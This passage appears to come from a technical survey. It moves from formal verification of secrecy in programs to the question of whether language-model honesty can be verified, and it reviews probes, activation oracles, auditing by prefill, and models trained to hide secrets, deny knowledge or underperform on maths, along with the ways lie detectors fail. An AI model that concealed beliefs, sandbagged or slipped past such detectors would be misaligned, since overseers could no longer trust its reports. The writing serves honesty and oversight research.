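The first line creates r with an arbitrary value. A remembers earlier values of x, so the translation keeps a separate copy for each assignment, x1 and x2. "A knows that h = 1" then becomes

∀h′ ∀r′: (x1 = h′ ⊕ r′ ∧ x2 = r′) ⇒ h′ = 1

If h = 1 and r = 0, A sees x1 = 1 and then x2 = 0. In every case that fits what A has seen, the second value forces r′ = 0 and the first then forces h′ = 1, so A knows the secret.

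If we delete the last line of the program, the condition x2 = r′ disappears. Then h′ = 0 and r′ = 1 also fit, so A does not know h. The solver checks such a formula by searching for a counterexample like this one. If there is none, A has the knowledge.

The standard way to reason about assignments would miss the leak. It finds what must be true before x := h for a condition to hold afterwards by replacing x with h in the condition. But K_A(h = 0) doesn't mention x, so it stays the same, as if A had learned nothing from the assignment. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore also treat the assignment as an announcement that the new value of x equals h. Everyone knows the program, but only those who see x can use this equality to learn h.

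They tested the method on the dining cryptographers, with these times in seconds:

| Diners | Cryptographer 0 cannot identify another payer | Cryptographer 0 knows whether a diner paid |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 31 | 0.05 |
| 100 | over 600 | 0.15 |
| 200 | over 600 | 1.27 |

This was a large improvement on the earlier method in *Automatically Verifying Expressive Epistemic Properties of Programs* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2023). That method took 70 seconds to check anonymity for ten diners, while MCMAS took 0.18 seconds. It was slow partly because the software connecting it to the solver could not handle alternating "for all" and "there exists", so the tool had to write out every case.

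The earlier method could already distinguish what an agent knows before a program runs from what it knows afterwards. Suppose the program is x := y and the agent sees only x. If y is true, the agent knows after the run that x is true. But it cannot know beforehand that x will be true, because it cannot see y.

These tests reduce Chaum's protocol to one assignment, which sets x to the XOR of all the announcements. Each diner sees x, her own two coins and her own "I paid" bit, but not the individual announcements, which Chaum's diners all hear. As with the earlier MCMAS models, the anonymity check would therefore pass even if every coin always landed on heads.

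### What a person still has to decide

The translation handles how variables change, but a person still has to label each variable with the agents who can see it. Belardinelli and colleagues also checked two simplified versions of the card game Pit, which have the same assignments but different labels. Anne and Bob each put a card on the table and take the other's. The program stores the two cards in temporary variables before swapping them. Nobody sees these variables if the cards lie face down, but everybody does if they lie face up, and then the third player, Cath, always learns one of Bob's cards.

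A person also has to choose which fact should stay hidden and what to assume at the start. *Epistemic Verification of Information-Flow Properties in Programs* (Boureanu, 2024) gives the example of ThreeBallot, a voting system in which each voter fills in three ballots, ticking her chosen candidate on two of them and every other candidate on one. A candidate's vote total is therefore the number of ticks for that candidate minus the number of voters.

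The ThreeBallot program adds up the ticks, and the property to check is that a public observer does not know that voter 1 voted for candidate 1. The model assumes that every candidate received at least one vote, because a unanimous result would reveal everyone's choice.

The voting system posts all the ballots on a public board in random order, but the observer in the model sees only the totals. With a long list of candidates, few sets of three ballots would add up to a valid vote, so someone who had glimpsed one of a voter's ballots might be able to find the other two on the board and work out her vote. The check cannot detect this because the individual ballots are not among the observer's visible variables.

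The method of Belardinelli and colleagues also requires that programs have no loops and assumes that everyone knows the program's text. When a program calls a language model, there is no comparable text for that step. The method also assumes that everyone sees which branch a program takes, so a test on a secret counts as revealing the result even if both branches do the same thing. This can cause false alarms, but it is the safer mistake because the two branches of a real program may take different amounts of time, which could reveal the result.

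## How does a claim of honesty differ from a claim of secrecy?

A secrecy claim says that an agent does not know some fact, ¬K_j p. What the agent says or believes does not matter. A claim of honesty connects what an agent says with what it believes. If assert_i(p) means that agent i asserts p, and B_i p means that i believes p, we can write honesty in two ways:

- Strict honesty: assert_i(p) ⇒ B_i p. The agent asserts only what it believes.
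- Lenient honesty: assert_i(p) ⇒ ¬B_i ¬p. The agent never asserts what it believes to be false.

Strict and lenient honesty differ when the agent has no opinion. A student who guesses at an exam answer violates strict honesty but not lenient honesty. If an agent never believes both p and ¬p, strict honesty implies lenient honesty.

Neither formula requires p to be true. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a stylised version of Sartre's story *The Wall*. Interrogators ask Pablo where his comrade Ramon is hiding, and Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house. He first names Madrid, which is false. When pressed, he names the cemetery, where Ramon happens to be. Both answers are dishonest, although the second, which Icard and colleagues call an "erroneous lie", is true.

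### Honest and truthful answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define honesty and truthfulness for an AI system that answers questions. They use two models of the system's environment. M* describes how the environment really works, and M^A describes how the agent takes it to work. For a question about a variable Y, such as today's weather:

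- The answer y is *truthful* if Y = y.
- The answer y is *honest* if Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ, where Pr_A is the probability according to M^A and o is what the agent observes.

An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess. The definition assumes that M* and M^A contain the same variables and that the agent is not mistaken about what it observes.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who has to rely on his linesmen to judge whether a player is offside, and they are right 99% of the time. If he repeats one of their rare mistakes, he is honest but not truthful. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but he wrongly thinks that someone has bribed them. When they correctly report that a player was onside, he rules him offside. He is honest too, because he says what he believes, but he made his mistake by misjudging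 the information he had, not by lacking it as the first referee did.

An agent's best guess can be something it doesn't believe. Suppose an agent gives sunshine a probability of 0.4, and rain and fog 0.3 each. "Sunshine" is the honest answer by this definition, although the agent thinks it is probably not sunny. If "believes" means "considers more likely than not", the same answer violates even lenient honesty. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that the question can be understood differently, for example as asking whether the agent believes any value to be the right one, and that the definition would then have to change. The conflict does not arise for yes/no questions.

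### Would the method for secrecy work for honesty?

Model checkers can establish that an attacker does not know a secret, so it is tempting to think that they could establish honesty in the same way. This argument from precedent has four premises, all of which are reasonable for a protocol:

1. We can describe all the runs.
2. We can say what each agent sees.
3. The facts of interest are variables of the model.
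4. If the model credits an agent with too much knowledge, the error is on the safe side.

*Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* (Halpern and Pucella, 2012) treats a protocol as a function from an agent's local state to the actions it can take. This function generates every run of the protocol once we choose the starting states. A trained language model fits this description well. Its weights are fixed numbers, and anyone who has them can calculate how likely each next word is after any prompt. There are far too many prompts to list (a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of length 1,000), but symbolic methods are designed to avoid such lists.

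The world that the model's answers describe is harder to specify. If Paris is the capital of France in every run, then every agent knows it, even one that observes nothing. Any wrong answer about a fixed fact would then contradict the system's own knowledge. To avoid this, we would have to add runs in which France has a different capital. But in those runs the training text would also have been different, and so would the weights. Nobody has a description of which worlds could have produced which training text.

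We can specify the information available to a language model more reliably than the information available to a diner, because the model's developer can record every input and every intermediate number. But the record contains too many candidates for the local state, including the prompt, the activations in any layer and any reasoning the model has written down. When checking secrecy, we can choose the most informative candidate to be cautious, just as analysts assume perfect recall, but there is no equally cautious choice when checking honesty.

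Only some questions are about facts that can be treated as variables, such as the cards in a simulated game or the temperature in a weather report. It is unclear what variable corresponds to "this plan is fair". Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent use the same variables and that every question refers unambiguously to one of these variables. They leave open what an honest answer would be if the variable corresponds to nothing in the agent's model of the world. Someone also has to decide which sentences assert which facts, much as users of BAN logic had to decide what each message meant.

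For questions where these three premises hold, the runs and local states determine what the agent knows, but not what it believes. To model belief, Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I*, add a *plausibility measure*, which ranks the possibilities that an agent has not ruled out. The agent believes p if it knows that p is more plausible than ¬p. They say the source of this ranking depends very much on the application.

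In one of their examples, an engineer tests a circuit that adds three bits. She sets the inputs to 1, 0 and 1, so the output should be 2, but the circuit gives 1. Either gate X1 is faulty, or X2 is faulty together with one of two other gates. If she considers explanations with fewer faults more plausible, she believes that X1 is faulty. But if she has no idea how often each kind of gate fails, she may consider one set of faults more plausible than another only when the other set includes all the same faults and more. None of the three explanations contains another, so she has no belief about whether X1 is faulty. She knows the same things in both cases, but "X1 is faulty" is a strictly honest report only in the first.

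### Using knowledge instead of belief

One way to avoid choosing a plausibility measure is to replace belief with knowledge. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, did this for software agents. FIPA, a standards body for such agents, required the sender of an "inform" message to believe its content. Wooldridge objected that nobody knew how to attribute such beliefs to programs. In his own language, the sender has to know the content:

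inform_ij(p) ⇒ K_i p

where inform_ij(p) means that agent i informs agent j of p. This requirement has an exact meaning for any program, because K_i depends only on the program's states. A simplified version of his example is:

```
x := 5
while x ≤ 6 do x := x + 1
inform(x > 6)
```

When the program sends its message, x is 7. Because x is one of its variables, the program knows that x is greater than 6 and so meets the requirement. However, if the last line were `inform(x is prime)`, the program would also meet the requirement, even though no part of it tests for primes. Wooldridge accepts this because he requires only that the sender carry the information.

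### Which way the errors fall

When checking secrecy, overestimating what an attacker knows is safer than underestimating it. Halpern and Pucella describe an extreme protocol called Duck-Duck-Goose, in which an agent sends her key one bit at a time. An analysis based on knowledge catches this leak, but one based on the usual symbolic attacker misses it because that attacker can't put a key together from its bits. Ignoring the limits of real attackers can cause false alarms, but if an attacker who deduces everything possible does not know the key, neither does a real one who sees the same messages.

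The secrecy formula ¬K_j p becomes harder to satisfy as we credit j with more knowledge. If we replace belief with knowledge in the two honesty formulas, they become:

- Strict: assert_i(p) ⇒ K_i p
- Lenient: assert_i(p) ⇒ ¬K_i ¬p

Crediting the agent with more knowledge makes the strict formula easier to satisfy. Suppose we show a language model the product of two large primes and ask for the last digit of the smaller one. The model doesn't know, so it guesses 7. If the digit is 7, the model passes the strict test because the product determines the answer, even though the model does not believe what it asserted. If the digit is 3, the model fails the lenient test because the product rules out 7, so a wrong guess counts as a lie.

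Knowledge also differs from belief in that it must be true. Pablo cannot know that Ramon is not at the cemetery, because Ramon is there, so his answer passes the lenient test no matter what he believes. The answer "Madrid" also passes unless Pablo's evidence rules Madrid out.

The strict test can also miss a true statement that the speaker believes is false. Suppose that the suspicious referee has himself taken a bribe to rule a player offside. His linesmen, who are always right, report that the player was offside. He thinks they are lying but rules the player offside anyway, for the money. He is dishonest, but his ruling is true and follows from what he has heard, so he passes both tests:

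| Speaker | Honest? | Strict test with knowledge | Lenient test with knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pablo, naming the cemetery | no | fails | passes |
| Trusting referee, misled by a rare mistake | yes | fails | passes |
| Suspicious referee, rejecting a correct report | yes | fails | fails |
| Bribed referee, making a correct call he doesn't believe | no | passes | passes |

Adding a plausibility measure does not solve this problem. Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* includes the axiom K_i p ⇒ B_i p, which says that an agent believes whatever it knows. If we credit an agent with too much knowledge, we therefore credit it with too many beliefs. In a model where the linesmen are always right, the suspicious referee would have to believe their report. We could add runs in which someone has bribed them, but then we would already have to know what the referee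 suspects.

Another option is to credit the agent with less knowledge. Halpern and Pucella use *algorithmic knowledge*, written X_i p, which means that agent i can compute p with a particular algorithm. For an attacker, the modeller chooses an algorithm that represents the attacks being considered. For a language model, we would need the algorithm by which it works out what is true, separate from the one by which it chooses its words. If we used its answers as the output of this algorithm, every answer would count as honest. Pucella's survey concludes that further progress in security will require a better understanding of knowledge with limited resources. Checking honesty requires this even more, because overestimating what the agent knows can lead us to approve a dishonest statement.

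The premise about safe errors is still defensible for very capable systems. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide when the agent's observations leave only one possible value for Y and the agent performs close enough to the best possible under every change to its environment. An agent this capable must have learned a nearly accurate model of how its environment works, so when its observations leave only one possible value, its best guess is always right. The trusting referee fails the condition on observations, and the suspicious one fails the condition on capability. If a system meets both conditions, a false answer cannot be an honest mistake, so the lenient test correctly classifies it as dishonest.

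The theorem covers almost all environments in which the agent makes a single decision that affects only its own reward. To apply it, we also need evidence that the system is capable enough, and a wrong answer is a reason to doubt that it is. The evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as the system steering ships around a storm while telling us there isn't one. Training does not remove the need for such evidence, since Friedl and colleagues also prove that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest agent.

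Any system that passes the lenient test in every run never asserts anything that its input rules out. This is a limited form of truthfulness, and for tasks such as summarising a document it may be most of what a user wants. But passing the test does not show that the system reports what it believes.

### A network that reads two bits

The choice of local state can decide whether a wrong answer counts as a lie. Suppose a small network receives two bits, x and y, and has to answer whether they differ. Its last layer carries only x, and it answers "yes" if x is 1 and "no" if x is 0. There are four possible runs:

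| x, y | Do they differ? | Answer | If the local state is the input | If the local state is the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | no | answer agrees with its knowledge | it does not know |
| 0, 1 | yes | no | answer contradicts its knowledge | it does not know |
| 1, 0 | yes | yes | answer agrees with its knowledge | it does not know |
| 1, 1 | no | yes | answer contradicts its knowledge | it does not know |

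If the local state is the input, it is different in each of the four runs. The network therefore "knows" whether the bits differ, and its two wrong answers fail the lenient test. If the local state is the last layer, it is the same for 0, 0 and 0, 1, and the same for 1, 0 and 1, 1. The network then never knows whether the bits differ, so all four answers, including the two correct ones, pass the lenient test and fail the strict one. Both analyses apply the definition of knowledge correctly.

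Now suppose a second network has a middle layer containing x, y and h = x ⊕ y, which is 1 exactly when the bits differ. It passes only x to its last layer, so it gives the same answers as the first network. The second network looks more suspicious because it computes the right answer and then discards it, while the first never computes it.

The definition of knowledge can't capture this difference. Since x and y already determine h, adding h to the local state does not distinguish any additional runs. Both networks "know" the answer at the input, and neither knows it at the last layer. To tell them apart, we would have to look for h among the activations, and even if we found it, we would still have to show that h is what the network believes.

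A secrecy question about the same networks has a clear answer. Suppose y is a secret and a user sees only the network's answer. The answer reveals x, but y can still be 0 or 1, so the user does not know y, whichever network produced the answer and whatever that network believes. The result is the same if the user also sees x.

### An agent with a belief register

Checking honesty is routine if a programmer gives the agent a belief register, an explicit list of what it believes. Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues (2006), in *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems*, present MABLE, a programming language whose agents have such lists. In their example, the program for agent 1 adds three beliefs to the list, one of which is a = 10. The agent then picks one of the three arbitrarily and sends it to agent 2 in an "inform" message. The property to check is strict honesty for one of these messages:

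AG(agent 1 sends "a = 10" ⇒ agent 1 believes a = 10)

where AG again means "in every state that the system can reach". MABLE translates the program and the property into the input language of SPIN, an established model checker, which confirms that the property holds. Wooldridge and colleagues then deleted the line that adds a = 10 to the list. They also let agents send messages without first checking that they believed them. The property now failed, because agent 1 could still send "a = 10".

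A designer can also enforce honesty by making an agent wait to send a message until it believes the content. If the agent never believes the content, it waits forever.

The beliefs in the register can be false. A MABLE agent learns the values of some variables only by observing them, and another agent may change those values afterwards. If agent 1 then reports an old value, it is honest but not truthful. It correctly passes the check, but it would fail a check based on knowledge.

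Checking an agent's honesty depends on having a precise definition of what it believes. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) uses AgentSpeak, a language in which each agent has an explicit set of beliefs, so "the agent believes p" has a precise meaning. The paper contrasts this with old software adapted to exchange messages with other agents. Nobody can prove that such software sends only what it believes, because there is no precise definition of when it believes anything. A trained language model has the same problem.

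Adding a register to a language model would not alone change this. The check compares an agent's messages with the register but does not test whether the agent relies on the register for anything else. A reader of a short program can see how the agent uses its beliefs, but a language model could pass the check by writing "I believe p" in the register whenever it was about to assert p.

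## Can anyone establish what a language model believes?

A language model has no register of its beliefs, so an overseer has to infer them from its answers or internal activations.

### What correct feedback can teach

Suppose a developer trains a system to judge whether code is correct. An engineer labels each piece of code, and the system earns a reward whenever its answer matches her label. The developer trains it only on code that the engineer labels without error. After training, users submit code with a bug too subtle for her to notice.

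Two kinds of system would do equally well in training. One reports its own best guess about the code. The other, which Friedl and colleagues call an *evaluation simulator*, reports what the engineer would say:

| Code | Engineer's label | Honest system | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | correct | correct | correct |
| Obvious bug | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Subtle bug | correct | incorrect | correct |

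Training includes only the first two rows, where the systems give identical answers, so the reward cannot favour either of them.

Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this. They make four assumptions:

1. The reward depends only on whether the answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations.
3. The evaluator does make mistakes in some other situation.
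4. The training method is indifferent between systems that answer optimally in training. As far as the developers know, it could produce any of them.

Under these assumptions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

For the proof, let Y be whether the code is correct, E the engineer's label and D the system's answer. A system could aim for D = Y or for D = E. In training, E always equals Y, so an answer that achieves one aim also achieves the other. Take a very capable system that aims for D = E everywhere. It answers optimally in training, so by the fourth assumption training may produce it. When the code contains the subtle bug, the system answers "correct" because the engineer would. We can choose this system to have an accurate model of the world, so it believes the code has a bug and its answer is dishonest.

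The result is worse if the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training. If she always overlooks a certain kind of error, for example, a system scores higher by repeating her mistake than by reporting the error. Friedl and colleagues prove that every system that answers optimally is then an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the system cannot predict them.

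The theorem about perfect feedback concerns what training can guarantee. It doesn't show how likely a simulator is or rule out detecting one after training. For example, the developer could plant a bug that the engineer would miss and ask the finished system about it. If the system answers "incorrect", it is not simulating this engineer, though it might be simulating a more careful one who makes mistakes only on harder code. The developer could also get around the fourth assumption by choosing between systems based on their internals, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this kind of feedback.

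It is also hard to get honest reports from a language model by paying for them. Statisticians know how to pay a forecaster so that she earns the most, on average, by reporting her real probabilities, but this works only if she wants the money. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model cannot receive the payment and might not care about it if it could.

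### What an overseer can learn from text

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue that no amount of training or scale makes honesty verifiable from text alone. In their example, someone asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. In world A the study exists, and in world B it does not. They call a system *epistemically honest* if it does the following with probability at least 1 − ε:

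- It gives a correct answer if there is one.
- It abstains if there is none.

They prove that a system that sees only the question cannot be epistemically honest in both worlds if ε is less than ½. The question is the same in both worlds, so the system's answer probabilities are too. To be honest in both, it would have to give the correct answer with probability at least 1 − ε and also abstain with probability at least 1 − ε. These probabilities add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

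The proof is valid, but the definition requires more than honesty. A system that has never come across the study and answers "I don't know" accurately reports what it knows. It still fails the definition in world A, because a correct answer exists there. The theorem therefore shows that a system cannot answer correctly without the necessary information.

The proof also does not depend on what the overseer sees. Even if the overseer can inspect every activation, the two probabilities still add up to more than 1.

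Mason and Anand prove another theorem in which the overseer does matter. The system can look at documents, and an overseer with limited resources rewards its answers. If a plausible answer takes too many resources to check in either world, the overseer sees the same thing in both and gives the same reward. They conclude that no learning algorithm can arrive at honest behaviour in both worlds.

This conclusion is too strong. The system may receive different documents in the two worlds, and training on questions that are easier to check may have taught it to answer only when the documents support the answer. Equal rewards mean only that training on these particular cases does not make it more honest.

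An overseer o can certify an answer only if it knows the answer is honest (K_o honest). It does not know this if it cannot distinguish the present run from one in which the answer is dishonest. The dining cryptographers protocol uses indistinguishable runs to keep the payer anonymous, but here they prevent the overseer from certifying an honest system.

The engineer is in this position when she reads "correct" about a piece of code, because either an honest system or a simulator could have written that word. We can give her more to observe, just as we could show cryptographer 0 the hidden coin. If she has all the weights and activations, and these determine what the system believes, then she knows whether it is honest in the sense of K_o, but she still needs a way to work out the answer.

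### Measuring confidence and restraint

Mason and Anand also measured how well various signals identify fabricated answers. They report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a signal ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

When models from four families were asked how confident they were, their stated confidence was higher for fabrications than for correct answers, with an AUC of only 0.28 to 0.36. Reversing the ranking gives an AUC of 0.64 to 0.72, so on these questions the text did help to identify fabrications. However, an overseer would have to know beforehand that the ranking needed reversing.

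A model's *token entropy* worked slightly better, with an AUC of 0.757. At each step, a language model assigns a probability p to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the entropy is −Σ p log p. It is low if the model strongly favours one token and high if the probabilities are spread out.

Half of the 200 questions in the main test had no answer. Without checking, the systems answered correctly or abstained appropriately 75.8% of the time. If a checker could verify 30% of the answers, checking the longest ones raised this rate to 87.6%, and choosing which to check by entropy raised it to 90.2%.

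Entropy misled the checker when models cited sources, because the models produced invented references more fluently than real ones. Mason and Anand acknowledge that entropy measures a model's confidence in what it is generating, not whether the output is true. Entropy doesn't measure belief either, because a system might tell a practised lie without any rise in entropy.

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, give credit for abstaining, so their measure avoids the problem with Dr. Yamamoto. They wrote 3,000 questions that a model should be unable or unlikely to answer, about invented entities, events after its training data ends, very obscure facts, and values missing from a document. Two of their three scores measure restraint:

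- EHQ₁ is the share of questions on which the model abstains or hedges.
- EHQ₂ is the share on which it avoids an unqualified wrong answer.

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It answers 20 correctly and 10 incorrectly, all without qualification, and abstains on the other 70. Its EHQ₁ is 0.7 and its EHQ₂ is 0.9. The third score compares the model's stated confidence with how often its unqualified answers are right. Combined scores for 14 models ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although nearly all of the models were good at finding information that was in a document.

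These differences matter to users, but a model that refused every question would score 1 on both measures of restraint. A model that misremembers a fact also gets the same score as one that knowingly makes it up. Şenol and colleagues state that they do not observe what a model knows internally.

### What would make an internal state a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal state that marks claims as true or false and helps determine the model's output. The usual tool is a *probe*. In the simplest kind, a researcher gives the model a statement and records the activations at one layer as a list of numbers x. The probe calculates w·x + b and classifies the statement as true if the result is positive. The researcher chooses w and b using statements whose truth is already known.

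A probe that gets most statements right has found something that correlates with truth, which might not be a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein set out four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about things we would expect the model to know.
- *Coherence*: it treats "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as opposites, gives the same verdict when we rephrase a claim, and also works for combinations of claims.
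- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading it works across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works for plants.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, when producing its output.

In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to classify statements accurately as true or false. The training statements contained no negations. Adding negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to the test lowered the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Accuracy stayed low even when the probes had some training on other negated statements.

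Adding negations to the training data is easy but doesn't solve the general problem. Researchers have to train probes on statements whose truth is settled, and the true ones are usually also the ones that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe, so a probe could have learned to detect any of these three properties.

We can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent system assigns probabilities to "even" and "odd" that add up to 1. Burns and colleagues built a method on this idea, but it also failed on negations. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that many properties other than belief are coherent too.

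The evidence is mixed on whether models represent truth in a uniform way. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating activations for true statements from those for false ones differed between plain and negated statements about cities. A model might therefore track truth differently for different kinds of statements. If so, we could still say that it has beliefs in some sense, but we couldn't use a probe trained on one subject to find out what it believes about another.

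To test whether a model uses an internal state, researchers edit the state and check how the output changes. Suppose we change a model's activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" counts as false, and then ask what to take on a walk in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper, it was probably relying on that state. This test is harder to apply to belief than to grammar. If we change a noun from plural to singular, we know that the next verb should change from "are" to "is". The expected change is less clear for a belief, because an honest system and a liar can both use the same true belief to produce different answers.

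The network that computed h = x ⊕ y and then answered using only x has an accurate h, but editing h does not change the answer, so h fails the standard of use. By these standards, h does not count as a belief, so the network's wrong answers do not contradict one.

Suppose another network computes h and always answers the opposite. Editing h changes its answer, so this network does use h. With only one question, we cannot tell whether it is lying or using "yes" to mean "no".

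*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that the states that can be used to detect deception can differ from the states that control it. A probe can therefore be accurate even if the model does not use what the probe detects. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that language models may have no state that meets all four standards. In that case, they think it would not be very useful to say that language models have beliefs.

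### Models with planted secrets

To test a method for reading beliefs, we need a model whose beliefs we already know. Researchers have tried to create such models by training secrets into them. In an early attempt in 2024, Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers could often still recover the right answer. But such a model might have learned to answer Bob wrongly by reflex, in which case its answers would not be lies.

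In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use secret knowledge while concealing it. One gave advice suited to a female user (or, in another version, a male user) but denied knowing the user's gender. Another gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. A third followed instructions written in Base64, a simple encoding, but would not reveal their content.

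The researchers checked that the models had learned the secrets. For example, the model with the gender secret had to choose between two answers, and the right one depended on the user's gender. It did about as well as a model given the gender in the prompt.

A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to discover each secret. The most effective methods needed no access to the activations. One was to begin the reply of the model being tested with "My secret is:" and let it continue. Another was to have that model write the user's next message instead of its own. With these methods, the auditor identified the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. They worked less well for the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that word in English, but asking for it in another language helped.

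The auditor also did better when it had information from inside the model, though this helped less. One method, the *logit lens*, shows which next words the model already favours at an intermediate layer. Another uses a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks the activations into features that people can label. Both were less effective when the auditor asked about the secret directly, because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving what it is hiding. Probes have a similar problem, because a probe applied to the model's denial of a belief may find nothing if the belief isn't active at that point.

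Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations in plain English. They insert an activation vector v from the model under investigation into the oracle, at a placeholder in the oracle's prompt:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, and the formula scales v to h's length before adding it. The oracle can then answer a question such as "What is this person's favourite food?" It learned to do this from about a million examples, which included identifying the instructions a model had received and predicting text near the passage that produced the activations.

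On the encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used activations. On the secret word, it scored 21%, compared with 4%. In another test, models learned facts about 100 invented people, and the oracle had to recover those facts from activations on a sentence containing only a person's name. It was right about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the open models answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

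Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often give wrong answers and have not learned to express uncertainty. An oracle is also a language model itself, so an overseer who uses one still faces the problem of establishing what a language model believes.

### Do the planted beliefs exist?

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reviewed seven families of models with planted behaviours and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For example, a model that has learned to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or learned to say so as a reflex.

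They therefore trained 13 models that reason in writing before they answer, and kept only conversations in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. When asked to translate a sentence into French, a model whose secret was the user's gender wrote in its reasoning that the user was female, and chose the feminine "allée". When asked directly about the user's gender, it wrote in its reasoning that it should deny knowing, and then denied it knew.

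To check that the belief was more than a reflex, Cooney and colleagues tested the models in new situations where it was relevant. The two models with a gender secret built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the belief 78% of the time on average, and those built on the older Qwen 3.5 did so 60% of the time. By comparison, one of Cywiński and colleagues' female-gender models assumed the user was male 23% of the time. Models that had learned to do badly at maths on purpose reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

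Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this method is circular. To prove that a model is lying, they must already have a way to detect what it believes. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that someone can detect in at least one setting, and the lies that matter most may leave no trace in the written reasoning.

They tested three detectors that do not read the reasoning:

- The *Apollo probe* learns to distinguish activations under instructions to be honest from those under instructions to deceive.
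- The *Did-You-Lie probe* asks the model whether it lied and examines the activations at its yes-or-no answer.
- The *unrelated-questions detector* asks 50 yes-or-no questions about other things and looks at how likely the model was to say yes to each.

The table gives median results. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so random guessing scores 0.5.

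| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three did much worse when the model had learned to lie in training than when it was prompted to lie. The Apollo probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, as its AUC shows. But its balanced accuracy was close to chance because Cooney and colleagues had set its alarm threshold on ordinary conversations, and that threshold no longer suited the new ones.

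A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. This result is partly due to selection, because the researchers had chosen conversations whose reasoning revealed the belief.

The original paper on the Apollo probe reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues found an apparent mistake in how the code chose the threshold. With the mistake corrected, the probe caught 73.2%.

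### Probes outside their training conditions

Training a probe raises the same problem as training the code checker. If a probe is trained only on conversations in which the model tells the truth, "this claim is true" always goes together with "the model will endorse this claim", so the probe may learn to detect either. The two differ only when the model lies. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) therefore recommends training on both truthful and deceptive conversations when labelled examples are available. It also warns that a probe's doing worse than chance on deceptive conversations doesn't by itself show that the model has lost track of the truth.

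The same paper tested probes trained to tell whether a model had instructions to deceive. The probes did not consistently rank the model's actual lies above its honest answers, because a model can have such instructions without following them.

Sometimes the information is in the activations, but a probe uses the wrong direction to detect it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), probes trained on other examples had AUCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about insider trading, and 0.606 on a test where models deliberately underperformed. Probes trained on examples from the tests themselves reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The activations contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers in every case, but the direction learned from other examples did not transfer well, which is a failure of uniformity by Herrmann and Levinstein's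 standards.

One could train a separate probe for each kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe trained for a given kind was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases. Many of the probes easily detected some kinds, such as evasion and forgery, so the probes may partly be detecting a general intention to deceive. The tests covered conversations, not systems that plan and act over many steps.

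Role-play makes it less clear which statements a lie detector should flag. A model playing a conspiracy theorist may contradict what it says elsewhere, and whether its falsehoods count as lies depends on whether we ask about the model's beliefs or the character's. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of eight probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing such characters. Many of the probes failed to flag falsehoods reliably, especially when they had to distinguish correct from incorrect answers by the same character.

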